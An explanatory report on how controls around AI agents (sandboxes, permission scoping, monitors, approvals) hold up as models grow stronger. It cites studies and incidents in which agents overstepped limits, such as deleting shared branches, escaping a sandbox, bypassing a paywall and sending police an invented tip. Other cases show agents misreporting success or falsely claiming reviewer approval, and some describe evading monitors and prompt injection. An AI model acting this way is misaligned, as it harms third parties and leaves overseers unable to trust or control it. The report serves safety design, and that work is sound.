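# Which Controls on AI Agents Weaken as Models Get Stronger

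## What an AI agent is and what controls are put around it

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. An agent asked why a test fails can open the files, change a line, run the test, look at the result and try again, whereas a chatbot stops after answering the question. Most of the public evidence about how agents behave comes from programming.

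Because agents take actions, the companies that run them use controls, which are measures outside the model's training that limit what an agent can do or catch what it does wrong. A company typically sets up these controls for a particular model, then leaves them unchanged when it switches to a stronger one. Some of the controls may have worked only because the old model was bad at something, and nobody may have written that down.

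### How an agent works

A model only turns text into text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop. It can request a tool, but other software has to carry out the request. That software, called the harness, is the ordinary program around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and applies rules to them. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* gives much the same definition. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop that runs the model. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about controls because a rule can sit anywhere in that software.

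Suppose a company that sells invoicing software uses a coding agent to work on bugs that customers report through a public web form. The agent reads a report, edits the code, installs the packages it needs (software that other people publish), runs the tests and proposes a change. A developer then merges the change into the product or rejects it.

A customer reports that the totals on exported invoices are a cent too high. The harness sends the model the report, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. This first call is to open the file that computes totals. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a call to run the tests. Two tests fail, the harness adds the error messages to the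 input, and the model outputs another edit. This continues until the model outputs a finished proposal or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

Every effect the agent has on the world starts as a tool call, so the harness is the natural place to put a check. But a single shell command can start a program that does thousands of things, and the harness checks only the command, which may reveal little about what the program will do. Another problem is that everything reaches the model as text, with the company's instructions and a stranger's bug report in the same stream. The model has to determine which of them has authority.

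### Five controls

Permission scoping limits which files, accounts and credentials the agent has. The invoicing company's agent can read the code and propose changes, but it has no password for the customer database and no permission to merge them. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay from mid-2025, compares this to an office key that opens one door. It adds that companies can restrict agents more tightly than staff, because they can start a fresh copy for each task and give it only the access that task needs.

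Sandboxing puts the agent in an isolated computing environment, meant to keep it away from other systems and the internet. When that essay came out, two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, already ran each copy in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The invoicing company's sandbox needs at least one opening, because its agent has to fetch packages from somewhere.

A structured workflow fixes the order of the agent's steps in advance. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes taking each new feature of an iPhone app through a plan, a build, a review by two other models, fixes and a merge. A session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led the other coding agents through these steps and approved their plans, so the order seems to have held only as long as that model followed it. A company can also write the order into the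 harness as ordinary code.

A monitor is a reviewer, often a second AI model, that checks what the agent does. It can check each action before it takes effect or go through the record later. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

Approval controls block certain actions until a reviewer agrees to them. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate alone doesn't show whether the requests were harmless or users weren't paying attention. Anthropic thinks users pay less attention over time, and gives this as a reason for offering an automatic reviewer. A writer at Understanding AI reports that they often didn't understand what Claude Code was trying to run or why,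 and ended up giving it blanket permission for many common commands.

Companies usually run several of these controls together. This is sensible because some would hold against any model, while others work only if the model misses a flaw in the control or the reviewer can follow the model's work.

### Three sources of harm

The most ordinary one is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might clear a database that looks like a test copy but is shared with other teams.

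In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message to take over an agent that reads it. The invoicing company is exposed because anyone can fill in its bug form. A report could describe a real rounding error and also contain a paragraph asking the agent to send the company's source code to an outside address. Even a capable model may treat that paragraph as part of its job.

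The agent can also overstep its limits to finish the task. Anthropic's article lists cases from an internal incident log: an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning initiative that the user did not intend. The deleted branches began with a misread instruction, so the line between overstepping and an honest mistake is not sharp. The distinction is still useful because overstepping is hard for a reviewer to spot. There is no hostile reasoning to find, and each step looks like competent problem-solving carried somewhat too far.

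*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for such conduct. About 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misreporting of success. Agents merged changes without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had given its approval. In one session, the agent reported in its closing summary that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. For the invoicing company, a 2% rate means that either problem is unlikely on any one bug report but would recur over a year of them.

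Anthropic's list also includes a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tested every release for it. For the purpose of designing controls, such a model resembles one that oversteps and also tries not to get caught.

### What "stronger" covers

The essay at Understanding AI argues that none of this is especially new. Organizations have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own ends, and they manage the risk by limiting access, reviewing work before it ships, rolling it out gradually, and requiring proposals that a human can read. The essay also argues that competition will not force banks and hospitals to drop human review, because they already accept slowness in exchange for safety. A reader replied that a sandbox works only if the AI is not capable enough to break out of it, and that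 human approval works only if the AI cannot talk people into approving. The essayist had said in closing that they did not really believe in superintelligence, and the reader argued that much of the essay's case depends on this.

That argument probably shouldn't be about superintelligence, because the reader's two conditions involve specific skills, and a model can pass the relevant threshold in one skill while remaining ordinary in others. The word "stronger" can refer to at least four separate changes.

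One measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this for METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. People often misread it as the time an agent can run unsupervised. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found that model's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours. METR considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks does not extend far enough.

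Longer tasks increase the risk a control has to handle, even if the model is no more likely to do harm with each action. If each action has a small chance p of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in ten thousand, that chance is 0.5% for a run of 50 actions and 39% for a run of 5,000. A stronger model may well make fewer mistakes per action, but it would have to make about a hundred times fewer to offset the longer run.

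A second change is that models get better at finding flaws in software. To find an error in its sandbox's code, the invoicing company's agent would need much the same skill it uses to trace a rounding error through unfamiliar code. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it wrote that without safeguards, misuse of the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage, and it had a less capable model answer queries on some topics. It also reported that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so both kinds of strength can arrive in the same release.

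Agents may also give more persuasive explanations. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the option was assigned at random, its merits alone can't explain so high a figure. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to defer to the agent, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. But the result suggests that an expert's signature is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it appears. It doesn't establish whether a stronger model would raise the figure, and there isn't much room above 86%.

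The last change is the volume of work that agents produce. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them and produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, an automatic check reviewed every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. The team's output was about 2 billion tokens (word fragments), a third of the roughly 6 billion that an earlier version of the project had used. Reading that much would take one person decades of full-time work. Nobody had to read the proof to trust it, because the programming language Lean lets a computer check every step. The invoicing company has no equivalent check, since its tests cover only the cases that somebody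 thought of.

Everyday work is moving in the same direction, at least at the companies that have gone furthest. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's agents did six hours of interactive work for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported from Anthropic's own figures that the company's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a person.

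Anthropic is not a typical employer. *SWE-chat* (2026) gives a wider view, with about 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects. In 18.3% of sessions in February, agents wrote at least 99% of the code that users kept. By early September, that share had risen to 52.6%. Users still often steered the agents, correcting them, rejecting their work or reporting a failure in 45.7% of the prompts analyzed from Claude Code sessions.

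### Finding out how strong a model is, and whether the controls hold

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, so that a test does not underrate it. METR does this on a small practice set before the real measurement. Its staff choose a suitable harness for the model and fix failures caused by the setup, and later they check that the model had enough room to work in. A company that skips this step may conclude that a new model cannot find flaws in the company's sandbox, when the model failed only because it had the wrong tools.

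In red-teaming, people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. At the invoicing company, a red team might file bug reports containing hidden instructions and see what the agent does.

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards work against a model that tries to cause harm. The testers give a model a harmful aim in a realistic copy of the deployment, with the usual controls in place, and count how often those controls stop or catch it. The result applies only to that model and that set of controls, so the invoicing company would need to repeat the evaluation after replacing either.

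## How to tell whether a control depends on the model being weak

Repeating a control evaluation after every model change is slow, and it covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. A quicker first step is for a company to write down why it believes each harm won't happen, then check whether any of those reasons amounts to "the model isn't good enough".

### The substitution test

A useful entry names one harm and one reason it can't happen, such as "The agent cannot leak the password to the customer database because the password isn't anywhere the agent can reach." Someone can check that claim, but not "The sandbox is secure," because it names neither a harm nor a reason. Two engineers may agree that a harm is impossible for different reasons, and they will only find out if they write their reasons down.

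The next step is to imagine replacing the model with the most capable adversary possible, with the same tools, files, credentials and network openings. This adversary can find any flaw in any program, can explain anything convincingly, and wants to do the harm, but it still can't use a password it doesn't have. If the claim is true even of this adversary, the control doesn't depend on the model being weak, and nobody has to guess how strong the next model will be. If the claim fails, the company can see from how it fails what the control relied on the model lacking.

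Assuming hostility is reasonable even for a model that has behaved well for months, because an agent may follow instructions that a stranger hid in a bug report, or it may overstep and get around an obstacle without any ill will. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, reports that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody wrote down. In one of its examples, a Claude model escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

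### Four classes of control

Claims fall into four classes. The adversary can defeat some by exploiting a mistake in the software, some by misleading a reviewer, and some by ignoring a rule, and it can't defeat the rest. This classification and its names are new to this report, but the ideas behind them will be familiar to security engineers.

| Class | A claim at the invoicing company | What would make it false |
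|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The agent cannot leak the database password because the password isn't anywhere it can reach | Someone gives the agent the password |
| Flaw-dependent control | The agent cannot send source code to a stranger because the sandbox's network filter allows only package downloads | The agent finds and uses a mistake in the filter or its settings |
| Reviewer-dependent control | The agent cannot put harmful code into the product because a developer reads every change before merging it | The developer misjudges a change |
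| Willingness-dependent control | The agent will not follow orders in a bug report because its instructions forbid it | The model doesn't obey |

In Anthropic's general version of the fixed limit, credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether a user, an attacker or an inventive model tries to extract them. This limit prevents the agent from leaking the password, but it may not prevent the agent from reading the customer database. If the agent can reach the database server over the network, the company is also relying on the server's login software to have no flaw. Software enforces almost every restriction on a computer, so the clearest fixed limits concern things that are absent, such as a secret that isn't stored on the machine or a copy of the data that nobody made.

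The network filter is different because a route out exists and a program controls what passes through it. How well that program resists attack depends partly on how many people have already attacked it. Across Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software held, while the filter the company built itself failed. This is a good reason to prefer standard parts, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep holding, since it shows only that the remaining flaws have been too hard for attackers to exploit so far.

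The agent has no permission to merge code into the product, so harmful code has to go through the developer. The company is then relying on the developer's understanding of the code, which becomes less reliable as the work gets more complicated. Anthropic reports that users find it harder to notice an agent going off track when agents write more ambitious commands.

Written instructions are willingness-dependent, and so is training, which Anthropic describes as shaping only what an agent tends to do. In a controlled exercise the company ran in February 2026, Claude Code sent a user's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, when it should have declined. Staff knew because they were running the exercise. Anthropic notes that in a real case of instructions hidden in a tool's output, the log would show only a successful, authorized request. Even good test results can understate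 the risk from repeated attacks. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, and an attacker could easily make that many, for example by filing bug reports.

A control that depends on the model's willingness to obey always fails the substitution test, because the adversary doesn't obey. It can still be useful, and it may even improve with a new model, since better training can make a stronger model more obedient. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, separates whether a model usually chooses safe behavior from whether people can halt or constrain it when it doesn't. An upgrade may make safe behavior more common without making the model any easier to halt or constrain.

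### Controls that belong to several classes

Real products don't fit neatly into one class, so the company should classify each claim instead of each product. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Only the two that operated outside the virtual machine's own operating system would have held if the agent had taken full control inside. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but a process outside it can exempt a command from the sandbox, and a tired user's approval can lead to that. So "the sandbox confines the agent" is partly a reviewer-dependent claim for Claude Code. By contrast, no component in Cowork's original design had the authority to grant an exception.

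The invoicing company can then combine the classes. Its source code could leave through the network filter or because a developer merges a change that publishes it, and a better filter would not prevent the merge. For each route, the company should find the control least likely to fail. It should worry most about the route where even that control is doubtful.

Two imperfect controls on the same route stop more attempts together than either does alone. If each misses 10% of attempts and the misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But a new model can weaken both at once. If each now misses 30%, 9% get past both, so tripling each control's miss rate raises the pair's ninefold. The two controls may also tend to miss the same attempts, in which case more than 1% got past both even before the new model.

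### Absolute skill and the gap between agent and reviewer

A model upgrade can make an agent better at finding flaws in a network filter, even though the filter itself hasn't changed. Such a filter holds until the agent is skilled enough to exploit the easiest flaw available to it. Nobody knows how much skill that takes. A year without an escape shows only that the old model lacked the skill or never looked for a flaw. The company can raise the skill required by finding and fixing flaws, perhaps with the new model's help, before giving that model the job.

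Reviewers are different because they can improve too. If a company replaces its agent and its AI monitor with equally better models, the monitor may do as well as before. If it replaces only the agent, the capability gap between them widens by the full size of the upgrade. A human reviewer can't be replaced with a better model in the same way, although better tools may help.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on this gap. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent it. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard therefore wins half its games against an equally rated Houdini and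 one in eleven against a Houdini rated 400 points higher.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They expected a model to be hopeless at a game below a certain general rating, to improve steadily above it, and to stop improving once it played as well as possible. The models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

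There were four oversight games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who is the Guard, picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

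Stronger models were better Guards in Debate and Wargames but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they improved in both roles, but faster as Guards. In Backdoor Code, they improved more as Houdinis because they more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker ones.

Suppose a Guard gains m points in its role for every point of general rating, and a Houdini gains k. If a company upgrades both by d general points, the Guard's disadvantage grows by (k − m) × d. Equal upgrades leave the odds unchanged only if k equals m. In Backdoor Code, the game most similar to the invoicing company's work, k is larger, so upgrading the monitor and the agent equally would still slightly increase the monitor's disadvantage. The odds depend on the gap in skill at the particular task, and general ratings are only a rough guide to that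 gap.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general points: 51.7% of the time for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Every link has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of links that works best. Direct oversight across the whole gap could not do better, because a single link is one of the options.

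These percentages don't transfer to a deployment, so 10% is not the chance that the invoicing company's developer catches a bad change. The fourteen models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines well past the data. The models are also far weaker than today's agents. The researchers acknowledge that the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, which most agents aren't trying to do most of the time, and the Guards worked without the other controls a company would have. Oversight probably does get less reliable in deployments as the gap grows, at a rate that differs a lot between tasks. Miss rates that companies have measured on working monitors are a better guide to how reliable it actually is. *Minimal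 Oversight* (2026) adds that results like these come without a theory of how to allocate oversight, which a company with few reviewers would need.

### From "unable" to "contained" in safety cases

AI developers face a larger version of this problem when they decide whether to release a model. One way to handle it is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Several British industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument for AI and illustrated them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

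- Inability: the robber is an infant.
- Control: the robber is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the robber doesn't steal.
- Deference: the head of the security service says the diamond is secure.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful.

An inability argument claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A red team lists the ways a model could cause one and designs safe stand-in tasks that the model would have to be able to do first. The developer then trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the training brought out the model's full ability, that the model won't become more capable after release, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the model and its users.

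A control argument also relies on evidence that a model fails at certain tasks, but the tasks involve getting past the barriers instead of causing the catastrophe directly. So a developer can switch from arguing that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe to arguing that it is contained, and remain just as dependent on the model's weakness. Clymer and colleagues note that if an AI watchdog does the checking, the developer also needs a separate trustworthiness argument for the watchdog. In the terms used above, an automatic reviewer is willingness-dependent as well as reviewer-dependent.

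*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that leading developers have since added safety cases to their policies. Inability has also become harder to argue. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic moved to a higher safety level, ASL-3, because of its increased capabilities in areas related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Developers still make inability claims, though. One claim in an Anthropic risk report is that the model has limited agentic capabilities, including in long software tasks. A claim like that can be false for a later model even if the safeguards haven't changed.

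*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will both fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both need the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. It concludes that developers will have to argue that their systems are trustworthy instead. This seems right for manipulation, where the barrier is a person's judgment. It seems wrong for controls in general, because even a very capable agent can't leak a password that isn't in its environment.

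The line between "can't" and "won't" also differs between schemes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) usefully separates systems that are capable of harm but restricted from systems that are incapable of it, but it counts trained refusals as evidence of incapability. Under the substitution test, a refusal shows unwillingness, so a company that treats it as inability will overrate it as a control.

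Clymer and colleagues doubted that isolation would work for very useful systems, because most cognitive work requires interacting with the world, which a tightly isolated system can't do. A company that wants the work done will feel pressure to loosen the isolation, whether or not the system could escape.

### When people loosen a control

The substitution test keeps the agent's access constant, so it misses failures that begin when people change that access. An adversary can't use a password it doesn't have, but a manager can give the agent that password. Managers are more likely to do this with a stronger model, because it seems more reliable and could do more with the extra access.

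Anthropic described this happening at the company itself in a May 2026 article. A year earlier, it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of the article such access was routine. The company presents this as a deliberate trade in which each failure could now do more damage, but failures have become less likely and not using the agent would mean giving up more than before. That can be a sound decision. Anthropic also points out that a tight boundary lets people supervise the agent less closely inside it, which means they loosen one control because they rely on another.

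But a good record is evidence only about how often an agent fails. If failures become ten times rarer and each does a hundred times more damage, the expected loss is ten times larger. A good record can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. If the invoicing company's agent has handled 300 bug reports without an incident, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per report, at the 95% confidence level.

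People can loosen a control without deciding that it is unnecessary. An approval screen that would still work gives no protection once a developer has switched it off. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, and notes that cost or negligence can lead it to skip oversight it could have carried out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction on a larger scale, between AI systems that undermine controls and a passive loss of control through over-reliance on AI.

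The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises organizations to anticipate what could go wrong and monitor their agents continuously. ASIS, an association for security professionals, quotes the document's advice to prioritize "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". The invoicing company could start by noting beside each fixed limit who can change it, and by rerunning the substitution test whenever the agent's access changes, even if the model hasn't.

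## Limiting what the agent is allowed to reach

Most fixed limits come from permission scoping, in which a company gives an agent only the files, accounts and credentials it needs for its task. People also use the term for much weaker arrangements, such as giving an agent a powerful account and asking it to use only some of the account's permissions, or leaving a password in a folder that the agent has had no reason to open. These arrangements fail the substitution test, even though they can look like scoping on a diagram.

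### From a task to a set of permissions

The invoicing company starts by listing what the task needs. To fix a rounding error, its agent has to read the code, edit a copy, download packages, run the tests and propose a change. It doesn't need customer records or other teams' code. The list should start empty, and the company should add an entry only if the task fails without it.

Next, the company issues credentials that match the list. For this bug report, it could issue a token that allows its holder to read one code repository and open proposals there, and expires after an hour. Expiry limits how long a leaked token stays useful, but it protects less as agents get faster, because they can do more in an hour. A cap on quantity, such as 20 records per task, doesn't weaken as agents speed up.

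Finally, software outside the model checks every call against the permissions. A check on the server that stores the code covers more than a check in the harness, because the harness receives only the command that starts a program. The server receives every request for the code, whichever program sent it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even for agents that mean no harm.

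Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the answer may have changed since. A "don't ask again" button does this by applying one answer to later commands that the user never sees.

They also recommended refusing access by default and granting it only by explicit permission. If a company forgets to permit something the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody soon notices, but if the company relies on a list of prohibitions and forgets one, the agent can do that thing and nobody has a reason to notice.

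### When scoping is only an obstacle

Giving an agent a narrow token is a slightly weaker control than giving it no credential, because it is flaw-dependent and works only if the server enforces the token's limits correctly.

A broad role is an even weaker control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automatic reviewer blocked the action. If the agent had lacked the authority to grant administrator roles, nobody would have needed to catch the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about files. To know whether someone could read a file, one has to check both the list of permitted readers and whether that person could change the list, or change who may change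 it.

If the agent shares a credential with a team of developers, it gets every permission that any of them needs, and the server's log can't show which actions were the agent's. Revoking the credential would also lock out the team, so people will hesitate to do it.

A secret within the agent's reach protects a system only until the agent finds it. An old configuration file may contain a working password that last year's model never came across, and a stronger model may find it while searching more thoroughly for something else. A credential is also within reach if the agent can get one by asking, so withholding a token is a fixed limit only if nobody else will give the agent one. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, reports that Claude requested an access token without human authorization for a dashboard whose data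 normally costs a fee, and got in without paying. The data consisted of public vote totals, and Claude neither viewed nor changed any voter registration records.

### Whether models leave excess access alone

A company that grants more access than a task needs relies on the model to ignore the excess. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often ten models ignore excess access in email, online shopping and file management. Each area had 20 skills, which are written guides to a kind of task, and 56 to 62 tools. The paper ranked skills and tools on five levels of privilege, from only observing to administrative or bulk control, but the models weren't shown the ranks. For many requests, a model could either combine narrow tools or use a broad one that required less input.

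The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests when they had to choose a skill for each one. The researchers then supplied the right skill, including its written limits, and asked the models to pick tools for 1,543 requests. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. On requests where a broader tool was more convenient, every model failed at least 75% of the time.

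The models named tools but didn't run them, so these rates don't measure harm. The researchers also wrote many of the requests to make broad tools tempting, and the scoring counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as overreach, even if it was no more powerful than the tools in that set.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale does not reliably bring restraint. GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. The larger Claude and Gemini models did better than their smaller siblings overall, but the larger Gemini model did worse on the plainest requests for tools. However, the failure rate includes empty or unreadable answers, which account for 22.8 of GPT-5.4's 66.6 percentage points. Counting only overreach gives a different picture of the tool test:

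| Smaller model → larger model | All failures | Overreach only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini → GPT-5.4 | 59.3% → 66.6% | 58.8% → 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% → 47.4% | 56.0% → 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1-Pro | 61.2% → 49.2% | 61.2% → 47.8% |

By this measure, the larger model showed more restraint in all three families, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of all ten models. The evidence that scale doesn't help is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures, though GPT-5.4 still did worse than the smaller model in its family at choosing skills. But the improvement is too small to rely on, because even the most restrained model overreached on more than four requests in ten despite being given the limits. Li and colleagues infer that software outside the model has to enforce the limits, and this holds on either reading of their data.

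### When a restriction gets in the way

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. It groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server that had a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

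According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence only wastes the agent's time against a fixed limit, but it matters a great deal for a flaw-dependent control, because each refusal may lead to another attempt. The control then faces far more attempts than its designers may have planned for, even though nobody is attacking it.

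In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, relying on written instructions to prevent harm. The instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On July 18, without having to get around any restriction, the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing.

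Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, and they then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A spam filter that Anthropic did not control had limited the harm.

The instructions listed what the agent must not do, and no one noticed the gap in the list, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted. The failure also didn't require a strong model, since Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line. A rule against submitting forms would have closed the gap, but only if the model followed it. Giving the agent saved copies of the pages, with no connection to the live sites, would have made a real submission impossible.

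In response, Anthropic is changing its training to make such conduct less likely, and it has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these behaviors. Turning off access is a much stronger measure than changing the training while it lasts. Once Anthropic restores access, the protection will depend on the monitoring.

Attempts to get around restrictions seem to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, puts them at under 0.01% of the model's outputs. But at that rate, a company whose agents produce a million outputs a month could still see up to 100 attempts.

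### How users widen permissions

Users can undo a limit without any help from the model. In Claude Code, they can write allow-rules naming shell commands the agent may run without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% did essentially the same by allowing an interpreter such as Python.

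Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about half of them had.

An interpreter is a program that runs whatever code it receives. Suppose a user lets the agent list files, search text and run the Python interpreter. The harness then allows any command that starts with "python". But a Python program can delete files, contact a server or start other programs, so the agent can do almost anything the user's account can do. The agent can use this freedom without ill intent, since writing a short script is an ordinary way to get a job done.

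A coding agent can often run any code it writes, even without a rule that permits it to run an interpreter. The invoicing company's agent is allowed to edit the code and run the tests, and since tests are code, it can run whatever it puts in them. A list of permitted commands therefore does little to confine it. The limits have to apply to the files, credentials and network connections that a running program can reach, because a script can't use a password that isn't available to it.

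Many users had also stopped checking commands one at a time. About 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks bypassed. Some of those users may have been working on machines with nothing valuable on them, so these figures don't measure how much was at risk. But they suggest that a company can't assume its developers have kept the settings it chose. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles because people apply a protection correctly only if doing so is routine.

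In August 2026, Anthropic began making a mode with an automatic reviewer the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, Claude Code ignores any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but the rule applies again as soon as the user switches modes. Garner Health made the mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on hand-written command lists. This may well be an improvement, given how people were writing those lists, but it means relying on a reviewer's judgment for some of what the lists were supposed to do.

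### Tasks that need broad access

The essay at Understanding AI argues for tight limits on the grounds that each copy of an agent can be given a single task. An employee does many different tasks in a week, so the access they need is hard to predict, and strict limits slow them down. The access needed for a single task is easier to predict, and in most cases it won't include real user data. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again.

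This works well for the rounding error, where the company can list what the agent needs and inspect what it produces. But suppose the totals are wrong only for certain customers, and only in the live system. The agent might need real invoices, server logs or tax settings, and the company can't list which in advance because finding the relevant ones is most of the task. Companies will probably face this problem more often as they give agents longer tasks.

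Other tasks need broad access. An agent that manages cloud accounts must be able to change them. An email assistant must read messages from strangers and send replies, and starting a fresh copy for each message doesn't remove either ability.

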